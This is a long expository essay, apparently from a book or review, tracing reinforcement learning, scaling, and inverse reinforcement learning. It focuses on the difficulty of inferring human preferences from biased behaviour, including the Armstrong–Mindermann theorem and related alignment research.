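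The rule then turned out to describe the activity of brain cells that release dopamine. Wolfram Schultz had recorded these cells in monkeys and found that they fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead of the juice, and if the juice failed to come, they fell silent at the moment it was due. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern matches the prediction error, which is positive for an unexpected reward, zero for an expected one and negative for a missing one.

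Recordings that match a formula don't show that dopamine cells cause learning. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether they do, using a version of Kamin's experiment with a sugar reward. They artificially activated rats' dopamine cells just as the expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about the signal they would otherwise have ignored. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the account in 2022, reporting that dopamine release in mice better fitted a rule that works backward from rewards to their likely causes. Even so, few other ideas have done so well both in engineering and as an explanation of how animals learn.

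### Shared test sets and scale

While these methods were spreading, funders changed how they judged AI research. Funding for machine translation in the United States had dried up after a damning government-sponsored report in 1966, as the Communications of the ACM column recounts, and speech recognition was also known for big promises. In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a manager at the US defense research agency DARPA, found a way to fund speech research that made it harder for researchers to overstate their results. Every group trained its system on the same recordings, and a government laboratory then measured the share of words each system got wrong on recordings it had not seen.

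Shared test sets let researchers measure progress and copy whatever worked. They also removed any reward for resembling a human listener, because systems were scored on how many words they misheard, not on whether people would mishear the same ones. Fred Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, reportedly joked that his recognizer improved every time a linguist left.

ImageNet did the same for vision on a larger scale. Its yearly contest gave researchers 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. The categories came from WordNet, a dictionary begun by the psychologist George Miller. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network trained by backpropagation on two graphics processors. Given five guesses per picture, it missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Most of the field soon switched to neural networks.

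In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed a difference between networks and people that the contest score did not measure. They made pictures with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly saw a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly answered "elephant". The networks had learned to rely on surface texture, which worked on the contest's photographs, and the contest gave nobody a reason to check whether people relied on it too.

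After that, researchers increasingly gained accuracy by making networks larger. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of text fell smoothly as they added weights, data and computing. With enough data, doubling the number of weights cut the error by about 5%. Laboratories could now estimate how much a larger model would improve before paying to train it, which they could not do with any theory of human thought.

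### The argument of "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton's 2019 essay turned this history into advice. Its case for building in only general methods rests on three premises:

1. Computing keeps getting much cheaper, over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.
2. Search and learning improve as computing grows, with no obvious limit.
3. Built-in knowledge eventually stops paying off and makes a system harder to scale up.

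The first two have held up well. The third is a generalization from cases, and it depends on what counts as building in knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that the networks that succeeded on ImageNet had human insight built in. Their designers had arranged the connections so that a network could recognize an object anywhere in the picture. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried a network without most of that structure. It did somewhat worse than the older design when they trained it on ImageNet alone, but better when they first trained it on 300 million images. As with the models of people's choices between gambles, built-in knowledge mattered less when data was plentiful.

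### The case for human-like knowledge

Two years before Sutton's essay, Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued for nearly the opposite course in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They wanted machines to have what young children seem to have: a basic grasp of physical objects and of other people's goals, the habit of explaining events by their causes, and the ability to build new ideas from familiar parts. They left open how much of this is innate.

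Their evidence was that people learn from far less experience. A network from DeepMind had practiced the Atari game Frostbite for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practiced for two hours. People could also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have needed retraining. Lake, Tenenbaum and Ruslan Salakhutdinov had shown an alternative in 2015, a program that treated a handwritten character as a sequence of pen strokes. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, it picked out another example of the same character with an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people.

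Neural networks have since learned much of what Lake and colleagues asked for. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, which learns to predict how a game will respond and uses the predictions to plan. After two hours of play, it scored nearly twice as high as people on average across 26 Atari games, but far below them on Frostbite itself. In 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard network on thousands of small puzzles with made-up words. It learned to combine familiar words in new ways about as well as people did, and made similar mistakes. Lake and colleagues seem to have been right that these abilities matter, but researchers did not have to program them by hand.

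### Language models and human knowledge

As of late 2026, language models can solve famous open problems in mathematics. This is strong evidence for Sutton's advice, because mathematics requires long chains of reasoning built from reusable parts, and developers achieved this without a theory of how mathematicians think. In 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned to predict text and used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers, without showing it any worked human solutions at that stage. The model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

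Lake and colleagues' point about experience has lasted better. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments, roughly a hundred thousand times as much. That difference may not matter to a company with the whole internet to train on, but it matters more for learning what one particular person wants, since that person will only ever provide a little data.

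Language models also differ from Leela, which learned without human games. DeepSeek's model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing before it received any rewards. In a 2025 interview, Sutton doubted that language models follow his lesson, because they imitate people instead of learning from their own experience. Their success shows that researchers don't have to write human knowledge down as rules, but not that a machine can do without that knowledge.

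Language models learn people's habits of thought from text, as well as facts. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models, like people, judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable. Both tend to accept the invalid argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers". So a language model contains a model of people, which nobody designed and which may be wrong in ways nobody has checked. Training a model to predict text rewards the right answer in some places and the human error in others. After 81 − 38 in an answer key, the best prediction is 43, but on the worksheet of a child who hasn't learned to borrow, it may well be 57.

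## Inferring goals from behavior with a noisily rational human

Researchers were using machines to infer people's goals well before language models learned human habits of thought from text. They had to supply a model of human behavior themselves, and most chose the noisily rational model. A version of its equation came from psychology, and cognitive scientists later helped develop more realistic alternatives, but the simple model has remained the standard.

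### From behavior to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the program looks for behavior that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published early methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the approach is attractive because nobody has to specify the preferences by hand. Good driving, for instance, is much easier to demonstrate than to write as a scoring rule.

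Skalse and Abate point out that people use these methods either to build a machine that imitates an expert or to learn what a person prefers. If the goal is only imitation, a wrong reward function does no harm as long as the machine imitates the expert well. Learning what a person prefers requires the reward function itself to be right. Alignment mostly needs to learn preferences, and this is harder to check because nobody can look up a person's true reward function.

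Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behavior was optimal, but many reward functions still fit it. For example, a reward of zero for every outcome makes all behavior equally good, so it fits any behavior. To choose among the candidates, they favored reward functions that made the observed behavior much better than the alternatives.

But people make mistakes, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) noted in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that often no reward function then makes their behavior both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. For example, a taxi driver who takes the direct route on Monday and a pointless detour on Tuesday can't be minimizing distance on both days.

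The noisily rational model allows for the detour:

P(a) = exp(β · V(a)) / Σ exp(β · V(b))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and V(a) is how much that option is worth to them, including its later consequences. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to a power. The denominator sums over every available option b so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options are worth 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. When β is 0, they choose at random.

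A program infers values from choices by solving the formula for the values. If someone picks one of two options 73% of the time and β is 1, the first must be worth 1 more than the second. Developers use this two-option form to train chatbots on human ratings.

### A rule from psychology

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a more general rule in 1959, in *Individual Choice Behavior*. Each option has a strength, and the probability that a person chooses it is its share of the total strength. If two options have strengths of 4 and 1, the person chooses the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. Writing each strength as exp(β · V(a)) turns Luce's rule into the noisily rational model. Luce derived his rule from the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available.

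The economist Gérard Debreu objected almost immediately. In the usual version of his example, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus. The company then adds a red bus, identical except for its color. Luce's rule now gives each option a third of the choices, which means the commuter drives less often because of a bus that differs only in color. A real commuter would presumably keep driving half the time. Psychologists found many other violations, and *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) cites decades of experiments in which people systematically break the assumptions behind classical models of this kind.

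Ziebart and colleagues derived the exponential formula from the principle of maximum entropy, without relying on psychology. The principle is to choose the probabilities that fit the data while assuming as little else as possible. They applied it to whole routes instead of single turns. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. If the driver chooses one turn at a time, the separate route gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues considered this a defect and gave each route a third.

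As in the bus problem, if the two overlapping routes differ by only one side street, people's actual choices may be closer to 50%, 25% and 25%. Ziebart and colleagues had an engineering reason for their choice, and it predicted their data better, but the principle they started from is about how to handle missing information rather than how drivers think.

### Learning from taxi drivers

Their data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The road map had more than 300,000 segments, which the researchers described by features such as speed limit, number of lanes and type of turn. The program learned what each feature was worth to the drivers:

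1. Start with a guess at the costs, and use the formula to work out how probable each route is.
2. Calculate how many miles of each kind of road the drivers should then cover on average.
3. Compare this with the miles they really covered. If they used more interstate than expected, make interstate driving less costly.
4. Repeat until the two sets of figures match.

Listing every route would take far too long, but the program can work backward from the destination, much as minimax works backward through a chess tree. At each junction it stores one number that sums up all the routes from there. When each turn always leads to the same place, as on a road map, the program can find the best fit through repeated small improvements, without getting stuck at a worse one.

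The researchers then gave the program the start and destination of 7,403 other trips. On average, its most probable route matched the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance. The fastest route scored 72.4%, and the version that chose one turn at a time scored 77.3%.

This is good evidence that the model can predict routes, but it doesn't show that the learned costs were the drivers' real preferences. A driver who avoids a road because they wrongly believe it is slow behaves just like one who dislikes the road. The difference hardly matters for predicting the next trip, but a navigation system designed to help the driver would need to distinguish the two cases.

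### When mistakes are not random

Suppose someone picks a healthy meal over a burger 80% of the time when ordering ahead, but only 30% of the time when passing the shop and able to eat at once. With β at 1, the healthy meal's value minus the burger's is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the healthy meal, which gives ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first case and ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 in the second. Under the model, the two cases therefore imply opposite preferences. Changing β can't resolve the contradiction, because it changes the size of each difference but not its sign.

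If the program pools the data, its answer depends on how many choices come from each situation. With equal numbers from each, the person chooses the healthy meal 55% of the time, and the inferred gap is 0.20 in its favor. If the person makes three-quarters of the choices while passing the shop, the gap is 0.30 in favor of the burger. More data in the same proportions reduces the uncertainty of the estimate without changing the answer.

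A person who counts immediate pleasure double can produce both percentages with one set of values. For example, the healthy meal might be worth 3.63 more in later health and the burger 2.24 more in pleasure.

| | Ordering ahead | Passing the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the healthy meal | 80% | 30% |
| Gap under the noisily rational model | +1.39 | −0.85 |
| Gap if immediate pleasure counts double | 3.63 − 2.24 = +1.39 | 3.63 − 2 × 2.24 = −0.85 |

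The choices are still noisy in this account, but the difference between the two situations is systematic. The two percentages don't show how strong the bias is, because counting pleasure triple, with values of 2.51 and 1.12, would produce them too. They also don't show that the choice at the shop is the mistake, because a person who undercounts pleasure in advance would produce the same percentages.

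### Models of tempted and misinformed people

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this kind of bias into the human model using hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value and k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

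Evans and colleagues distinguished people who foresee this from people who don't. In their example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a donut shop and she goes in. Beth has similar preferences but knows what would happen, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Alice's walk makes little sense under the usual model. If she wanted a donut, she passed up a nearer donut shop, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking.

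Their program modeled many possible people, with different preferences, beliefs, levels of impatience and amounts of random noise, and calculated how well each would explain the walk. In one test, a person visited the donut shop twice and the cafe once, by Beth's long route. The program calculated a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. A model without temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts and could explain the cafe visit only as noise.

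Evans and colleagues had no true answer to check against, so they asked 50 people to judge the same three walks, and 54% said the person preferred the cafe. They took this as support for their model, but the support is rather weak. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The result does suggest that many people don't simply count visits, since counting would favor the donut shop.

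Another experiment gives a better reason to think the simple model is incomplete. Judges who wrote their own explanations for a single walk often suggested that the person had a false belief. The person might not have known that the nearer donut shop was open, or might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The program and the judges agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation for each walk. But once false beliefs are possible, a few choices rarely identify one set of preferences, and the program could only report a range of possible preferences.

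### Inverse planning

Evans and colleagues drew on research in cognitive science as well as on inverse reinforcement learning. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum studied how people work out one another's goals. Participants watched a figure move through a simple maze with several possible goals, and at various points rated how likely each goal was.

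Baker and colleagues proposed that an observer infers a figure's goal by imagining how a sensible person would plan for each possible goal, then asking which plan best fits the figure's movements. They modeled the sensible person as noisily rational. A version of the model in which the figure could change its goal along the way had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average ratings. A version with one fixed goal did less well, because people revised their opinion when the figure turned around.

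Cognitive scientists and engineers were using almost the same mathematics by 2009, but Baker and colleagues had tested it as an account of the observer. Their result suggests that people interpret others as roughly rational, but it doesn't show that they are. A program that copies human observers might also inherit their misunderstandings. Evans and colleagues seem to have recognized this problem, since they listed finding a standard other than human judgment as a priority for later work.

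Later models dropped the assumption that people plan all the way to the goal. In 2020 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, modeled a person who works out part of a plan, carries it out and then plans again. Such a person can use up a key on the wrong door and only then notice that they need it elsewhere. A program with this model can still infer the person's goal, while one that models people as nearly optimal planners tends to infer a different goal from the wasted key. This method of inferring goals descends directly from Simon's bounded rationality and from heuristic search.

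### What a wrong human model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the loss by simulation. They wrote programs that each planned with one bias, such as optimism, short-sightedness or an exaggerated sense of control, and then tried to infer the reward function from the behavior. Asking real people what they want wouldn't have provided a true answer to check the inferences against, because interpreting their replies also requires a model of the human.

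When the inference program assumed noisy rationality instead of the true bias, it often ended up further from the truth than its starting guess. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to a small reward nearby because the larger one is beyond that range. The program infers that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one.

When the program knew the bias, it could learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In a driving simulation, each driver had one of four reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward function they had, so their behavior revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead also merged, except that those who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake. Observing the three-step drivers therefore removed about half of the uncertainty over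 which reward function they had.

Chan and colleagues also found that an approximate model was often good enough. A program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a program that modeled short-sightedness incorrectly. This is the most encouraging result for cognitive science, because psychologists are better at identifying kinds of bias than at measuring them in a particular person. But the researchers programmed exactly one bias into each simulated person, while real people have several at once.

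Skalse and Abate proved which errors the noisily rational model can tolerate. Under a strict standard, the inferred reward function must rank all possible ways of behaving in the right order. The model still meets this standard if β is wrong, but not if anything else is. Under a looser standard, the inferred reward function only has to identify the best behavior correctly. The model then works for anyone who, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any other, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. Someone who prefers healthy meals on reflection but usually buys the burger fails this condition. The older assumption of perfectly optimal behavior tolerates no error under either standard.

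Both results hold only if the program has exact information about how much the person discounts the future and how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that an error in either one, however small, can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. In 2022 they had presumed that a nearly correct figure would give a nearly correct answer.

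A loan shows how this can happen. Suppose someone values a reward tomorrow at 99% of the same reward today. They are indifferent to receiving 990 points now and giving up 1,000 tomorrow, so their behavior doesn't reveal whether their reward function includes such loans. For a program that assumes 98%, each loan is worth 10 points, and a loan a hundred times larger is worth 1,000. The person behaves the same way with or without the loans, so the program infers the same reward function in both cases. Under the 98% assumption, however, the two cases are very different, so the program must be badly wrong about at least one of them. Published estimates of how much people discount the future also vary a good deal, so nobody can supply the exact figure.

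Few people's values contain anything like an enormous hidden loan, and the theorem only rules out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem, but then someone has to make sure that the restricted set still includes the true one.

Hong and colleagues proved that a better human model lowers the upper limit on the error in the reward. This is consistent with the earlier result, despite seeming to contradict it, because they assumed that a single reward function fits the data best, which excludes the loans. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption rarely holds in practice. They also object to measuring error by the distance between numbers. Reward functions that give a meal +0.01 and −0.01 are very close by that measure but lead to opposite choices.

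The guarantee is also weak for patient people. For an error in the discount rate, Hong and colleagues showed that the error in the human model is at most

2nR · |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

where n is the number of possible actions, R is the largest reward, γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ\* is the person's real one. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this comes to 400, which is far too large to rule anything out. With factors of 0.5 and 0.4 it is under 3.

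In their experiment with real players, ten people steered a lunar lander toward a landing pad, and the only unknown was the pad's horizontal position. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred position became more accurate as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behavior into the human model. This supports using better human models when the possible goals are few and simple. The result was favorable partly because only one number had to be inferred, so nothing like the hidden loans could arise.

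### Why the simple model has lasted

Researchers use the noisily rational model largely because it is convenient. It has one adjustable number, and Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong value for that number does little damage. In 2008 the model worked on a road map with hundreds of thousands of segments. By contrast, Evans and colleagues had to consider preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and noise together, and did so by going through the combinations in a very small world. A researcher who gives up the simple model must also decide which biases to include, and as Ho and Griffiths tell engineers, there is no general model of human behavior to plug in.

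The noisily rational model is also often good enough. If people's biases change how often they make mistakes but not which option they choose most, the model can still find the best behavior. Even a wrong reward function may predict well what people will do. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that infers that this person loves smoking will correctly predict that they smoke tomorrow, but it will miss that they would want help quitting.

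Recent work has made the alternatives more practical, but the gains in accuracy so far look modest. Cousins and colleagues studied how people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, some people had considered only whether a patient had dependents, so a parent of one counted the same as a parent of four. Others had counted how many facts favored each patient. Cousins and colleagues built a model that first learns how a person simplifies each fact and then combines the results. Some versions combine them with the same two-option formula that the noisily rational model uses. The new model matched or exceeded the accuracy of earlier models.

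Its main advantage is that people can read the learned rules and decide whether they agree with them. This matters to some of the people such a system would affect. One participant in the earlier interviews worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank patients by the wrong priorities. Measuring how accurately a system predicts choices would not show whether that worry is justified.

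*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) offers a more general way to describe people with limited memory and changing patience. In this framework, what a person remembers can be a choice that carries a penalty, so forgetting need not count as random noise. Benthall and Lujan have not yet fitted the framework to data, so it is not yet known whether it would infer anyone's preferences better than the one-number model.

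## A proof that behavior alone does not separate goals from errors

Every ready-made model of humans is wrong somewhere, so it would help if a program could work out from behavior both what a person wants and how they go wrong in pursuing it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior doesn't contain enough information for this, even if the program knows what the person would do in every possible situation. It also argues that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when many explanations fit, doesn't solve the problem.

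### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner p takes the reward function R and returns behavior π, a rule for what to do in each situation, so p(R) = π. The person's good sense and biases all belong to the planner. A person who always takes the best option has a different planner from someone who counts immediate pleasure double.

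Suppose Ann has a beer in front of her and drinks it. At least three combinations explain this:

| Planner | Value of drinking | Value of leaving the beer | What Ann does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher value | 1 | 0 | Drinks |
| Perverse: takes the option with the lower value | −1 | 0 | Drinks |
| Indifferent: drinks whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | Drinks |

A helpful machine should offer the rational Ann another beer and take the glass away from the perverse one. What the machine does makes no difference to the indifferent Ann.

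Watching Ann on other occasions doesn't rule out any of these. If she turns down a beer before driving, the rational version values refusing in that situation at 1, the perverse version values it at −1, and the indifferent version simply refuses. The same method works for any behavior, however complicated. We can score whatever the person does in each situation as 1 and everything else as 0, then add a planner that picks the highest score.

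For any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behavior when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and return the behavior. Ann's drinking is therefore compatible with her caring only about a tidy garden.

This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell dealt with. If people always chose the best option, researchers could remove much of the doubt about their goals by watching them in enough different environments. Here the program already knows what Ann would do everywhere, so more observation wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result about corrupted reward signals to show how badly the machine could do. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits Ann's behavior.

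### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem all the time, since endless theories fit any set of data, and they usually favor the simple ones. The perverse and indifferent planners look contrived, so a preference for simplicity might be expected to eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

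1. Take any planner and reward function that reproduce Ann's behavior. Running the planner on the reward function gives the behavior, and the instruction to do so is short. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself.
2. A few extra lines turn the program for the behavior into any of the contrived pairs. For the indifferent planner, they would be "ignore the reward function and do this".
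3. The contrived pairs are therefore about as short as any pair can be.

Suppose the shortest program for everything Ann would ever do has a million characters, and each extra piece of code adds 100 characters. The contrived pairs then need at most 1,000,100 characters and the true pair needs at least 999,900, so the true pair is at most 200 characters shorter, or about 0.02%.

Another pair produces the same behavior as the true pair and is almost as simple. It puts a minus sign in front of Ann's real reward function and has her real planner reverse the sign before it starts, which adds only a few characters to the program. Simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes what Ann wants from the exact opposite.

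### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The result requires a "reasonable" programming language, in which small operations such as reversing a sign take little code, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Anyone who already knew the true pair could invent a language that abbreviates it to a single character, which would make it the simplest pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still wouldn't identify the true pair, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the program for the behavior.

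Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured but did not prove that the true pair is more complex than the contrived ones. The true pair has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, including why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The contrived pairs contain no such detail.

That is a good reason to think the true pair is long, but not to think it is longer than the shortest program for the behavior. If Ann's brain does plan toward goals, the shortest program for her behavior might run her true planner on her true reward function. The contrived pairs would then be slightly longer, since they add code to that program. I don't see how anyone could rule this out at present, but the difference would be only a few characters, and a different programming language could reverse it.

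A machine that acts for Ann would do opposite things depending on which account of her goals and errors it used. This difference answers a possible objection that the argument would apply equally to physics, where a physicist could put two minus signs into a theory so that they cancel out. The physicist can use either version of the theory because both predict the same experiments.

The theorem is compatible with knowing what Ann wants. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions," which don't come from observation alone. In a follow-up, *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong insisted that the theorem was neither irrelevant nor a form of radical skepticism. The theorem shows that any method for inferring goals from behavior needs some model of humans, but it doesn't show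 that cognitive science has a suitable one.

### Christiano's earlier argument

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined having a computer of unlimited speed, along with a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task was to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open.

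Machine learning researchers usually try to make a model more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes. A perfect model of the child who can't borrow gives 57 for 81 − 38. To get 43, a machine also needs a model of the child's errors, so that it can discard them. For this reason Christiano wrote that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He accepted that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

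Sutton's advice to rely on data and computing is little help here, because Christiano's computer already has all the data and computing it could use. But cognitive scientists don't automatically do better, since they also judge their models largely by how well they predict people. Christiano thought progress in cognitive science might yield an answer, but would more likely show that the question is badly defined. He suspected the most principled answer to what the brain optimizes would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what someone trying to help Ann needs to know.

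### Near-rational people and known goals

The most natural extra assumption is that people are nearly rational. This rules out the perverse planner, which always makes the worst choice. But it still allows the reward function that gives Ann a 1 for whatever she does, because she would be perfectly rational if she had that reward function. So researchers also have to restrict what people might want.

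Shah and colleagues tested this assumption and an alternative to it in 2019. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some foresaw the temptation and took a detour. Others were overconfident or underconfident about where a step would take them, and others had no bias. Each of these six kinds came with and without random noise, making twelve in all. The planner was a neural network that took a grid and its rewards as input and returned behavior.

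In one method, the network learned how a person planned from 7,000 grids with known rewards, and the program then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. In the other, the program was given none of the rewards. The network learned to imitate a perfect planner, and the program then adjusted the network and its reward estimates together to fit the biased behavior. Both methods assumed that a person plans in the same way on every grid. They also attached rewards to squares rather than actions, which makes it harder to explain whatever people do as what they want to do.

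To score each method, Shah and colleagues calculated how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards. These are the averages over all twelve kinds of people:

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that people plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume that people are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn how people plan from known goals | 89.5% |
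| Start from perfect planning, then learn | 86.4% |
| Learn without that start | 2.6% |

The 2.6% score illustrates the theorem. Without the near-rational start, the network was the best at predicting what people would do when the walls moved. For people with no bias or noise, it predicted 72% of actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from perfect planning. But the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, scoring 2.6% for every kind of person. This suggests that the network had learned the behavior directly and, much like the indifferent planner, made hardly any use of the rewards.

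All five methods planned with an inexact neural network. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planner that assumed people were flawless. It scored at least 87% when people had a bias but no noise, probably because most of them still ended up at a good square, but 9% when they had noise but no bias. In these grids, ignoring random noise therefore lowered the score more than ignoring systematic bias, the reverse of what critics of the noisily rational model emphasize. But the grids offered few ways for a bias to lead someone to the wrong goal, and no real people took part.

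Researchers do sometimes know a person's goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects this work with economics, gives the example of a tennis player who is serving and wants to win. If economists assume this goal and set some limits on what the player might believe, they can estimate those beliefs from the player's serves. Maia's developers made a similar assumption about chess players. But biases learned from tennis or chess are useful for other tasks only if people make the same kinds of mistake in those tasks. Shah and colleagues called this a strong assumption, because people use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

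### Asking people and testing them

Even if Ann says she wishes she hadn't drunk the beer, a program with no assumptions about people would treat her statement as more behavior to explain. She might have said it only because her sister was listening. Armstrong makes the same point about psychology papers. Such a program would treat them as more behavior by psychologists and would have no reason to accept their claims.

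Armstrong describes an optimistic case, in which people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the program learns enough from them to start using psychology papers as information. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate. For instance, people will pay more for something after seeing a high number. Armstrong argues that this bias is formally very close to a taste, such as paying more for chocolate because it tastes better, which people don't usually consider a mistake.

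Current language models are some evidence for the optimistic case, at least in everyday examples. They are trained on a great deal of writing about people's mistakes and can usually explain that a student who missed a deadline had underestimated the work. But they learned this from people's judgments, which are not always consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after reading an argument.

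In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If someone buys a burger but approves of choosing the healthy meal, their wishes are presumably the same in both cases, so the difference must come from bias. This comparison can't detect a bias that affects action and approval equally. It also doesn't show whether the action or the approval is closer to what the person wants, since Ann might approve of sobriety only because her friends do.

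Another option is to intervene and see how the person reacts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly picks from several options and learns from how often each one seems to succeed. Suppose two options succeed 40% and 20% of the time, but the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The options then seem to succeed 70% and 60% of the time, so the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options really do succeed that often. An observer who sees only the choices, and doesn't know the real success rates, can't tell whether the user is biased any better than by guessing.

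The observer can do better against confirmation bias. In this model, the surer users with that bias already are of an option, the more likely they are to dismiss its failures. The observer secretly makes that option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. But the test can't detect a bias that makes a user overlook some successes while noticing every failure, because that user reacts to the forced failures just as an unbiased user would.

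This test doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which holds even if the program knows exactly how a person would react to any intervention. The test works because Biechy and colleagues assume that the user learns correctly from whatever they perceive, so only the user's perception can be at fault. Deliberately making things go wrong for people would also be hard to justify outside an experiment.

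### Evidence about how people choose

The theorem treats two planners as identical if they always produce the same behavior, even by different steps. Evidence about the steps could therefore add information that more records of choices can't. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet instead of folding. Perhaps she wants the money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

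The two explanations give Alice opposite goals, but someone who could follow her reasoning could tell them apart. Either she works out the odds from the cards and calls if she is likely to win, or she studies Bob and calls if she is likely to lose. Newell and Simon collected evidence about reasoning by asking students to think aloud. Reaction times, eye movements and brain recordings can also provide some, and cognitive models can turn this evidence into an account of the steps in a person's reasoning.

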